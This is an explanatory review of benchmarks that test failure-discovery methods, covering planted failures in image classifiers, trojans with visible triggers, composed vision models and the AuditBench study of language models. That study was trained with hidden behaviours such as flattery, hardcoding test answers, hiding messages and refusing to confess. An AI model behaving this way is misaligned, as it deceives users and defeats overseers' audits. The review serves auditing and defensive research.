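On correlation slices, however, Domino did worse than a baseline that groups images using only their correct label and the classifier's prediction, as in a confusion matrix. This baseline puts all the missed diagnoses in one group and all the false alarms in another.

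The X-ray example shows why this works. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of the X-rays where the drain shortcut works and on 50% of those where it doesn't. It then misses 9 of the 450 collapsed lungs with a drain and 25 of the 50 without one. Of these 34 missed diagnoses, 25 belong to the slice, so grouping the missed diagnoses together gives a precision of 0.74.

A developer would learn little from this group, because they can already list the missed diagnoses and nothing in the list suggests that drains are involved. But over half of the settings are correlation slices, so a method could get a decent average score while finding little that a confusion matrix doesn't show. Any evaluation that includes such slices should report this baseline.

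### Listed failures that were not failures

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, re-examined the 886 publicly available settings, all of which use natural images. Many list more than one slice. The classifier did better on several of the listed slices than it did overall, despite the 10-point test, so Yu and colleagues kept only the worst slice in each setting.

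One possible reason is that a correlation slice has two parts that can behave differently. In the X-ray example, a classifier that tends to answer "healthy" will miss collapsed lungs without drains but do well on healthy lungs with drains. A 10-point gap over both parts combined doesn't mean each part has a gap that large. An evaluator who lists the parts separately should test them separately.

Scores on this benchmark are hard to compare across papers for the same reason. Domino's precision-at-10 on rare slices in natural images was 0.40 in Wang and colleagues' evaluation and 0.525 in Yu and colleagues' evaluation, which used fewer settings and only the worst slices.

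### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues wanted classifiers whose failures they knew in full, so that they could count a method's false reports as well as the failures it missed. Their test, SpotCheck (2022, revised 2023), uses computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes.

The classifier predicts whether a picture contains a square. A picture may also contain a rectangle, a circle or some text. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as colour, size and texture, and each feature takes one of two values with equal probability. A planted failure fixes the values of five to seven features. For example, a failure on pictures with a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text fixes the background's texture, the square's presence, colour and texture, and the text's presence. Fixing five features picks out about one picture in 32, and fixing seven picks out about one in 128.

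Plumb and colleagues mislabeled every training picture in the failure group but kept the test labels correct, then trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They repeated this for 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, its own classifier, and one to three planted failures.

They then checked that the classifiers had no other failures. Accuracy was about 99% on pictures outside the planted groups and close to zero inside them, so any other failing group must be very small. An average of 99% could still include a failing group defined by seven features, since such a group makes up less than 1% of the pictures. But eight features with two values each give only 256 combinations, so an evaluator can test every one.

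Few real failures arise because every training label in a group is wrong. Plumb and colleagues used this method because the alternatives often failed to create the failures they wanted. They tried each alternative on 50 separate configurations:

| Change to the group's training pictures | Configurations where the classifier learned the intended failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels with a probability of 50% | 36 of 50 |
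| Wrong labels with a probability of 30% | 5 of 50 |
| Removed from the training data | 0 of 50 |

Removing a group entirely had no lasting effect, probably because the shapes are so simple that a classifier can recognise a square in combinations it has never seen. The 30% rate, which rarely worked here, is the highest that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for their noisy-label slices. An alteration that creates a failure in one dataset may not in another, so evaluators have to test each classifier.

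### SpotCheck's results

Plumb and colleagues tested four discovery methods. PlaneSpot and Spotlight use the classifier's own representation. PlaneSpot reduces it to a two-dimensional map and clusters the images there, while Spotlight searches it for regions with many errors. Domino uses CLIP embeddings, and Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a separately trained network. The table shows their average results with both matching thresholds set to 0.8.

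| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |

PlaneSpot did best on both measures. Barlow's low false discovery rate is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation leaves out classifiers for which a method found nothing, and Barlow found fewer than half of the failures.

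When a classifier had more failures, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. One cause was that separate failures were merged into a single group. On average, 57% of the images in the failures that PlaneSpot missed were in merged groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten configurations where merging was worst. In eight of them, the failures were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering step had failed to use information that was in the map. This suggests that a person looking at the map could sometimes do better than the automated method.

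Every method except Spotlight was also worse at finding more specific failures. This may be partly because those failures cover fewer pictures, since a failure defined by seven features covers about a quarter as many as one defined by five.

All the methods had more trouble with failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The kind of feature affected PlaneSpot and Spotlight less than Domino and Barlow, which use representations from other networks.

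The methods' settings had a large effect. Plumb and colleagues varied one main setting for each method on 20 extra configurations:

| Method | Setting | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the decision tree | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of a group | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Domino | Weight given to errors when forming groups | 0.48 | 0.72 |
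| PlaneSpot | Weight given to the classifier's confidence | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Spotlight scored 0.15 higher than Domino in the main results, but a poor setting could lower Spotlight's score by 0.40. An evaluator who tuned one method and left the other at its default could easily reverse their ranking.

Two of Spotlight's settings had the same average discovery rate, 0.88, but performed very differently on failures with five, six and seven features. There may be no single setting that finds all of a classifier's failures.

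Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they knew the planted failures. A developer looking for unknown failures can't choose them this way, so the main results probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

### Moving to photographs

To see whether these patterns hold for real images, Plumb and colleagues planted failures in classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each classifier detected an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The less specific failures covered images containing one kind of object, such as zebras. The more specific ones also required another object to be present or absent, as in "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". They again mislabelled every training image in each group.

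Planting failures worked less reliably here than with shapes. Plumb and colleagues counted a failure as learned only if the classifier's recall (for example, the share of animals it detected) was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the group than outside it. Of 90 classifiers, 65 learned all of their intended failures: 26 of the 30 with one intended failure, 20 of the 30 with two, and 19 of the 30 with three. Plumb and colleagues excluded the other 25 from the analysis.

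The discovery rates were much lower than in SpotCheck, even with the looser matching thresholds of 0.5. The table also includes a smaller test on animal photographs from another collection, OpenImages, in which each planted failure was one type of bird and the recall threshold was only 0.3.

| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
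| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The OpenImages test used a looser threshold and included no failures that combined two objects, so its higher rates don't show that failures are easier to find in OpenImages than in COCO.

Spotlight did better than Domino on SpotCheck but worse on COCO. Plumb and colleagues suspected that CLIP, which learned from images on the web, represents photographs better than drawings of shapes, so they ran Domino on SpotCheck again with the classifier's representation in place of CLIP's. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's. This explains why Domino did poorly on shapes, but it doesn't fully explain why Spotlight did so badly on COCO. Explaining that would require a similar experiment with Spotlight on photographs.

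### Confounding from failures that classifiers did not learn

Leaving out the 25 unsuccessful classifiers also created a correlation between the number of failures and their specificity. Plumb and colleagues had chosen the two independently so that they could measure the effect of each, but classifiers learned some kinds of failure better than others. Among the failures that they did learn, the share of more specific ones was 54% with one failure per classifier, 47% with two and 40% with three.

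Classifiers with three failures therefore tended to have less specific ones, which are easier to find. Simply comparing classifiers with different numbers of failures would have underestimated how much harder discovery becomes as the number grows.

Plumb and colleagues dealt with this by training new sets of classifiers in which only one factor varied. To study the effect of the number of failures, they planted only single-object failures that classifiers had already learned individually. They compared 22 classifiers with one failure, 30 with two and 30 with three. To study the effect of specificity, they gave each classifier one failure and compared 22 single-object failures with 48 two-object failures. They had tried to plant 60 two-object failures, but the classifiers didn't learn 12 of them.

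As in SpotCheck, discovery rates generally fell as the number of failures rose, and all the methods were worse at finding the more specific failures. The best method also depended on the mix of failures. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a classifier had one single-object failure, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several, so an evaluator who tested only classifiers with one broad failure would have picked Domino.

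This approach removes the confounding but narrows the conclusion, which now applies only to failures that classifiers readily learn from wrong labels.

### How to read the scores today

These scores are mainly of historical interest, because they describe methods from 2023 or earlier, tested mostly on small image classifiers such as ResNet-18. *GH-ESD* points out that existing benchmarks mainly cover the classification of whole images, so they provide little evidence about models that locate objects, and even less about models that answer questions.

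Newer methods have scored higher. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of the nine combinations of data and slice type in the Domino framework. They also report that it had a discovery rate of 0.91 on a reduced version of SpotCheck, above PlaneSpot's 0.85. But their discovery rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those from the full version, so they may have copied these figures instead of measuring them on the same classifiers.

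Even the ranking of the older methods varies between benchmarks. PlaneSpot came first among the four methods on SpotCheck, COCO and OpenImages. But when Yu and colleagues compared it with Domino, Spotlight and their own method on the public Domino settings, PlaneSpot came last on every slice type. This may be partly because they ran the methods on CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot is designed to use the tested classifier's own representation. The types of failure also differed between the evaluations.

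### Planted and natural failures

The main objection to all these tests is that planted failures may differ from natural ones. When the failures are planted with wrong labels, this difference could favor methods that search the model's internal representation. Suppose a classifier learns to give the wrong answer for elephants only when they appear with people. It has to distinguish these images from those of other elephants, so its internal representation probably separates them. But a classifier that fails on elephants at night because its training data contained few of them might not represent them as a distinct group.

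The results fit this explanation. In SpotCheck, where all the labels in a group were wrong, Domino improved when it used the classifier's own representation. In the Domino framework, where most alterations were milder, the classifier's own representation did worse than CLIP's, except on correlation slices, where it was competitive. But the two tests also differ in their images and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

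Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that whether planted failures resemble natural ones is an open question. Their best evidence that the results generalise is that the effects of number and specificity appeared on both shapes and photographs. This is a good reason to believe the effects don't depend on simple drawings. However, the failures in the photographs also came from wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the effects hold for natural failures.

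Planting failures in photographs also leaves some doubt about what the failure is. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of animals in general but only 65% of elephants with people, a gap large enough to count as a failure. The classifier might detect 90% of these elephants by day and 40% at night, with equal numbers of each. The real failure is then "elephants with people at night". A method that returned exactly those photographs would cover half of the listed failure, which is enough at a recall threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

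Plumb and colleagues also made two-dimensional maps like PlaneSpot's for classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and looked in them for natural failures that earlier papers had reported. Many were visible, including lower confidence on blond men and on baseball gloves without people, but at least one, involving pictures of tiger cats, was not. Many of the visible failures formed small clusters or unusual shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss, and photographs of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a group. This was an informal inspection without scores, but it suggests that natural failures can be harder for automated methods to find than the planted ones.

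## Planting failures for methods that create their own test images or prompts

A method that sorts existing photographs into groups needs only the model's predictions, which the evaluator can save by running the model over the test set once. A method that creates its own inputs generates an image or writes a prompt, then uses the model's response to choose the next input. The evaluator therefore has to supply a working model that the method can query freely, and the planted failure has to appear on inputs that nobody has labelled.

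Some models from earlier benchmarks don't suit methods that create their own test images. The simulated classifiers in the Domino framework can't classify a new image without a label for whether it belongs to the slice. SpotCheck's classifiers can, but they were trained only on drawings of simple shapes, so their predictions on realistic images would mean little. Classifiers trained on altered photographs would work better, although they don't always learn the intended failure.

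Researchers have built models with known failures in three main ways: joining existing programs into a model with a known weakness, training a classifier to react to a visible trigger, and training language models to misbehave in specific ways.

### Composed vision models

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 object recognition models without training any of them. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute. For example, one model recognises birds but relies on a beach in the background. It handles a picture in three steps:

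1. An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for a bird. If it finds none, the model returns a low random score.
2. If there is a bird, a second network, SigLIP, checks whether the picture fits a description of the beach setting.
3. If it does, the model returns the detector's score unchanged. If it doesn't, the model lowers the score.

The planted failure mode is therefore birds away from beaches. Both programs accept any picture, so a discovery method can use its own test images. The evaluator also doesn't have to rely on the model learning the failure from altered training data, because the failure is built into the program.

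The 18 kinds of reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the gender and age of a person in the picture, and the state of the object, such as whether an umbrella is open. The face classifier FairFace replaces SigLIP for gender and age.

Thirty of the models reverse a stereotype. For example, one apron detector gives higher scores when a woman wears the apron, and its counterpart gives higher scores when a man does. The reversed models are a useful control because a language model could guess the stereotypical preference without testing anything, but would be much less likely to guess the reversed one.

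A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the reliance, but the main text is ambiguous about its direction. It describes α as a factor that multiplies the score, which would make 0.9 a very mild reduction, but it also describes higher values as stronger reliance. Measurements in the appendix support the second reading, since accuracy falls by less than five percentage points for α up to 0.3, drops sharply above 0.5, and ends up between 5% and 25%. So α is probably the share of the score that the model loses, although one line in the appendix contradicts this by labeling α = 1 as "no discount". On this reading, at α = 0.9, a bird that would score 0.80 on a beach would score 0.08 elsewhere.

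Grounding DINO has weaknesses of its own, so a report about a composed model could be true even if it doesn't match the planted reliance. SigLIP and FairFace also make mistakes, so the composed model doesn't follow the planted rule perfectly. Composed models, like Domino's simulated classifiers, also aren't a fair test for PlaneSpot, because they have no single internal representation of both the object and the attribute.

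### Scoring descriptions of a reliance

Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own discovery method, SAIA. SAIA is an agent, a language model (here Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that can run code and use tools. It can query the tested model, look up the real photographs with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones.

SAIA experiments until it reaches a conclusion about what the model relies on. It then checks the conclusion on ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its hypotheses and starts another round of experiments. The limit is ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

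The main measure in the evaluation, the predictiveness score, works in a similar way:

predictiveness score = images that score high or low as the description predicts ÷ images tested

Suppose the description is that the bird detector relies on beaches. If 9 of 10 birds on beaches score high and 7 of 10 birds elsewhere score low, the predictiveness score is 16/20, or 0.8. A description unrelated to the model's behaviour would score about 0.5 on average.

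SAIA's average score rose over the rounds at α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and approached the score of the true descriptions. It ended above all three competing methods. One was MAIA, a similar agent that doesn't revise its conclusion after a final check. Another ran ten such agents and kept the conclusion with the best predictiveness score. The third, based on an earlier method called Milan, ran no experiments and only described the highest-scoring photographs.

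Scores were lower for the weaker reliance and for the models that reverse a stereotype. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations about the world may keep the agent from considering unusual hypotheses.

The comparison may favour SAIA somewhat, because SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass nearly the same test that the evaluator uses to grade them. The competitor that picks the best of ten conclusions has a similar advantage, so the comparison with it is probably the fairest.

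The predictiveness score also doesn't measure how closely a description matches the planted answer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge that. They gave it the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a competitor, and it chose the closer match. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description in 59%, 60% and 62% of comparisons with the three competitors, where 50% would mean no difference.

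A preference rate of 60% could mean that SAIA was better for 60% of the models and worse for 40%. It could also mean that SAIA was better for 20% and the two methods gave equally good answers for the other 80%, with the judge choosing between them at random. In either case, both methods' descriptions might be wrong, since the judge has to pick one. Neither measure gives recall, the share of the 130 planted reliances that SAIA found.

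### Models that rely on two attributes

A smaller test comes closer to measuring recall. Li and colleagues made ten more models, each with two planted attributes. Five are AND models, which give a full score only if both attributes are present. One of them recognises benches and gives a full score only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five are OR models, which need only one of the two attributes, so a metal bench on a beach and a wooden bench in an office both get full scores.

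| Models | Method | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 AND models | SAIA | 4 (80%) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 AND models | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 OR models | SAIA | 1 (20%) | 1 | 3 |
| 5 OR models | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If attributes are counted instead of models, SAIA found 9 of 10 in the AND models and 3 of 10 in the OR models.

Li and colleagues think the OR models were harder because SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. Suppose SAIA concludes that the bench detector relies on wood, and checks this with ten wooden benches and ten metal ones. If none of the metal benches is on a beach, every wooden bench scores high and every metal bench scores low. The conclusion passes the check, and SAIA stops without finding that beaches also raise the score. In an AND model, the same check would probably fail because wooden benches away from a beach would score low,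 which would give SAIA a reason to keep looking.

Stopping at the first finding limits a method's recall. If a model has five separate failures and the method stops after confirming one, its recall is at most 20%. Benchmarks with only one planted failure per model can't reveal this problem, because finding one failure means finding them all. An evaluator who cares about recall should plant several failures in some models and let each method run until it has used a fixed budget.

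Early stopping could explain the one OR model where SAIA found a single attribute, but not the three where it found neither. A likely reason for those misses is that changing one attribute at a time often has no effect in an OR model. If the bench is on a beach, replacing wood with metal leaves the score unchanged, so wood looks irrelevant. For the bench model, SAIA concluded that the detector gives higher scores to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suspect it reached this conclusion because park benches are often wooden.

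These results are also quite uncertain because there are only five models of each type. If both types were equally hard and SAIA solved five of the ten models, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about 20% of the time.

A method can also miss a failure because it never generates an image that shows it. One model in the benchmark recognises ties but relies on the wearer being a man. The image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, so most generated images got a full score. Li and colleagues varied how often the generator drew men and women. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. A method that generated fewer images, or didn't prompt for a woman, could easily have missed it.

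### Trojans with visible triggers

For an earlier benchmark, described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 trojans into a ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A trojan is a planted rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the input. People can see and recognise all the triggers in this benchmark.

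| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Object that is naturally in the image | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

To plant the first two types, Casper and colleagues added each trigger to one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. For the third, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 that already contained the object. For example, the classifier learned to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Half of the pasted and style triggers work on any image, and the rest work only on images of one class. The green star makes the classifier label wallets as orangutans but should not affect how it labels other images.

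A method that searches an ordinary test set can't find most of these failures. No photograph in the set has a clownfish pasted into its corner, so the classifier's accuracy looks normal, just 2.9 percentage points lower on unaltered images than before planting. A method can find the trigger only by creating images that contain it or something like it.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of this kind, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method starts from a class, such as "cicada", and generates images that push the classifier towards it. If a trojan's trigger is a fork, a good method should produce an image that looks like a fork. The images are often strange and abstract, so people had to judge whether they revealed the trigger.

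One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For every trojan, each person tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Casper and colleagues' own two methods and the earlier method they built on were among the best. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

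Even a score of 50% would overstate how many people had recognised the trigger, because some would have guessed correctly. If everyone who didn't recognise it chose at random from the eight options, about 43% would have recognised it. The options also make the task easier than a developer's search for an unknown failure, which doesn't start with a list of eight candidates that includes the right one.

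None of the methods worked for the style triggers, even though these were among the most reliable triggers, with elephant skin causing the planted failure 100% of the time. Several of the methods generate a patch to place in an image, which is a poor way to represent a change to the whole picture. An evaluator therefore can't infer how easy a planted failure is to find from how reliably it can be triggered. A benchmark with only pasted triggers would have made these methods look considerably better.

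Casper and colleagues also tried using CLIP instead of people, which is much cheaper. CLIP was worse than people at matching the pictures to the triggers, so an evaluator who relied on it would have underestimated what the methods could reveal.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but Casper and colleagues' warning still applies that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. Planting a trojan tends to create a very strong association between the trigger and the wrong answer, and the association may be weaker in a real bug. They also note that 12 trojans and one multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for judging a method.

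### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted failures in language models for *AuditBench* by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to flatter the user constantly. Another is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treat everyone else normally. A third is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. The success rates don't carry over to vision models because the benchmark doesn't use images, but they show how much a score can depend on how a failure was planted.

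Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found confessions on about 9% of test prompts for transcript models and 51% for document models. A discovery method could have done well on such models just by asking, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess. They used either supervised fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions removed, or a technique called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The models trained with KTO confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways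 of discouraging confessions gives 56 models.

The discovery method is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It investigates a target until it has written 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), then lists ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges at least one prediction correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times per model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

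Because each model has one listed behaviour, the success rate is a form of recall. It doesn't measure precision, since a run can succeed even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. With ten predictions, a run can also succeed by chance, and an evaluator could measure how often this happens by running the agent on the unmodified Llama model.

### Success by tool

In every set, the agent could hold ordinary conversations with the target. Three of the extra tools give the agent other ways to get text from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's answer and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of a reply. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent sees all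 the results.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversation plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
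| Conversation plus honesty steering | 22.3% |

The basic tools made no real difference, while their scaffolded versions raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points. The agent often didn't use the basic tools properly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A low score on this benchmark may therefore reflect the agent more than the tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

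Some tools made the agent worse. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activations to make its answers more honest, but the steered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have, so the agent spent its time on false leads. Other tools that read or change the model's internals gave mixed results, and none did as well overall as the scaffolded tools.

An average can also hide that two tools find different failures. The agent with Petri's transcripts did slightly worse overall than the agent without them. But in 41 of 64 runs it identified models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 for the agent using conversation alone. For models that withhold help when animals might be harmed, the agent with transcripts succeeded in 37 runs and the other in 60. A developer who has the resources for both tools might want to use both, so reporting which behaviours at least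 one tool found would be more informative than reporting averages alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours, including these two. The 64 runs for each behaviour include runs on some of those models, so these counts may be slightly higher than they would be for models not used for tuning.

### Success by training technique

The method used to plant the behaviour affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with supervised fine-tuning against confessions, and in 22.2% of runs on transcript models with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

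Scaffolded text completion shows the difference most clearly. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript models. An evaluator who had tested only document models would have concluded that this tool finds more than 80% of hidden behaviours.

This is probably because document models learned about their behaviour from plain text, and text completion makes them produce plain text. The tool may be recovering traces of the training documents, which a model with a naturally acquired fault wouldn't have. User sampling raises the same concern. In one case, a model trained on conversations with Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and these messages led the agent to the hidden behaviour.

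On transcript models with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best was only 2.1 points better. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which training technique best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. They recommend testing tools on many types of model, which seems right, since the ranking of tools on the easiest models is a poor guide to their ranking on the hardest.

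Even the hardest models in AuditBench might be easier to audit than models with naturally occurring faults. Each of the 56 received narrow extra training on a single behaviour, which may leave clearer traces inside the model than a fault that develops during ordinary training. Casper and colleagues raise a similar concern about trojans.

### Whether the models have the listed behaviours

Training can plant failures that the evaluator didn't intend. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the transcripts from their first round of experiments, they found that some models finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always with KTO models. A bug in the training data caused it, because an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. An agent that reported this fault would have been right, but the benchmark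 would have counted the prediction as wrong. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

The opposite problem is a listed behaviour that the model barely shows. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama model. But a model can pass this check even if the difference is fairly small.

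Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models. These were smaller versions based on another language model, Qwen3-14B, which Sheshadri and colleagues had released alongside the Llama models. All 13 were transcript models with KTO. Kane and colleagues set two criteria in advance:

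- The model shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts that should trigger it.
- Its rate is clearly higher than that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference has to be above 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 models met both criteria. The other six were supposed to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, hide messages in synthetic data, or write reward functions with loopholes.

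A model could fail this test for two reasons. It might rarely show the planted behaviour, in which case a discovery method that doesn't report it is arguably correct. Or the unmodified model might show it almost as often. For example, an ordinary language model may already flatter its users, so a method that reports flattery could be right about the model without detecting anything the evaluator planted.

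Both reasons distort measured recall, in opposite directions. Suppose a method finds the listed behaviour in 6 of the 7 models that passed and in 1 of the 6 that didn't. Its recall on the full list is 7/13, or 54%. If the six failing models don't have their behaviours, the method's one hit among them was a lucky match, the list should contain only seven entries, and recall is 6/7, or 86%. If the behaviours are present but weak, 54% is the right figure, and 86% is the recall on only the failures that are easiest to provoke.

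Correcting AuditBench's published success rates with the 7 out of 13 figure would be a mistake, because those rates come from the larger Llama models. The Qwen and Llama models also seem to differ in practice. Flattery and self-promotion were among the behaviours the agent found most reliably in the Llama models through conversation alone, but the Qwen versions of both failed the check.

Kane and colleagues ran the check to select models for testing their own method, which trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model learns it. The method distinguished all seven selected models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B. This result isn't comparable with the success rates of an agent that starts with no hypothesis, because the weak cases had been removed and the method needs the evaluator to suspect the right kind of behaviour first.

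Evaluators who plant failures this way should run a similar check on the exact models in the benchmark before testing any discovery method. Reporting recall both for all the models and for those that pass would show how much of a low score is due to failures the models barely exhibit.

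## Testing against failures already documented in standard datasets

Instead of planting failures, evaluators can use a dataset on which earlier researchers found that ordinary training produces one. They train a model on it, run the discovery method without giving it any information about the failure, and check whether it finds the group on which the model performs poorly. This rediscovery test takes little effort, and the failure arises from training on correct labels, whereas SpotCheck creates failures by mislabelling groups.

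The best-known dataset for this is Waterbirds, in which a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds in images where the birds have been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The known failures are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women than the men, and the known failure is blond men.

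The table shows one of the Waterbirds classifiers that Konforti and colleagues trained. The last column follows from its accuracy on each group.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,722 | 99.7% | 8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 155 | 80.6% | 30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 44 | 63.6% | 16 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 775 | 94.7% | 41 |

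Accuracy is 18 points lower for landbirds on water than for all landbirds, and 29 points lower for waterbirds on land than for all waterbirds. At a 20-point threshold, only waterbirds on land would count as a failure mode.

### CB-SLICE's results

Konforti and colleagues compared their method, CB-SLICE, with five others on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, so the known failures are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. CB-SLICE got a nearly perfect score on a fourth test, which used pictures of digits with planted failures.

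CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "black bill" or "forest", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE picks the concepts that contribute most to errors and groups the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts.

In the table, the first number is precision-at-10 and the second is matched-group frequency, the share of the whole matched group that belongs to the failure. All the scores are for concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together.

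| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.72 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| Domino | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

CB-SLICE has the highest score in every column, but the set-up gave it an advantage, because a best-match score favours methods that return more groups. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE returned ten groups, while Domino, GEORGE and k-means returned four each and Spotlight returned two. Konforti and colleagues chose the number of groups for CB-SLICE with a signal from its own training, but used a clustering formula for the other four methods.

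The methods also differed in that CB-SLICE grouped only the images that the classifier got wrong, while its competitors grouped the correctly classified images too. The classifier made about 95 errors, so CB-SLICE's ten groups had fewer than ten images each on average. If a method sorts all 3,696 validation images into four groups, the average group has 924 images. Only 155 of the images show landbirds on water, so a group of average size can't have a matched-group frequency above 0.17 for that failure.

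The confusion-matrix baseline would put the misclassified landbirds in one group and the misclassified waterbirds in another. Of the 38 misclassified landbirds, 30 were on water, and of the 57 misclassified waterbirds, 16 were on land. The matched-group frequency would be about 0.53, more than twice that of any of CB-SLICE's competitors in the table. CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still clearly better, but it improves on the confusion matrix by much less than it improves on Domino.

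CB-SLICE's vocabulary also included the answer, because its model learned four concepts that describe backgrounds along with 112 that describe birds. A developer who didn't already suspect the background might not have included the background concepts. HiBug2 had the same advantage, because Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels.

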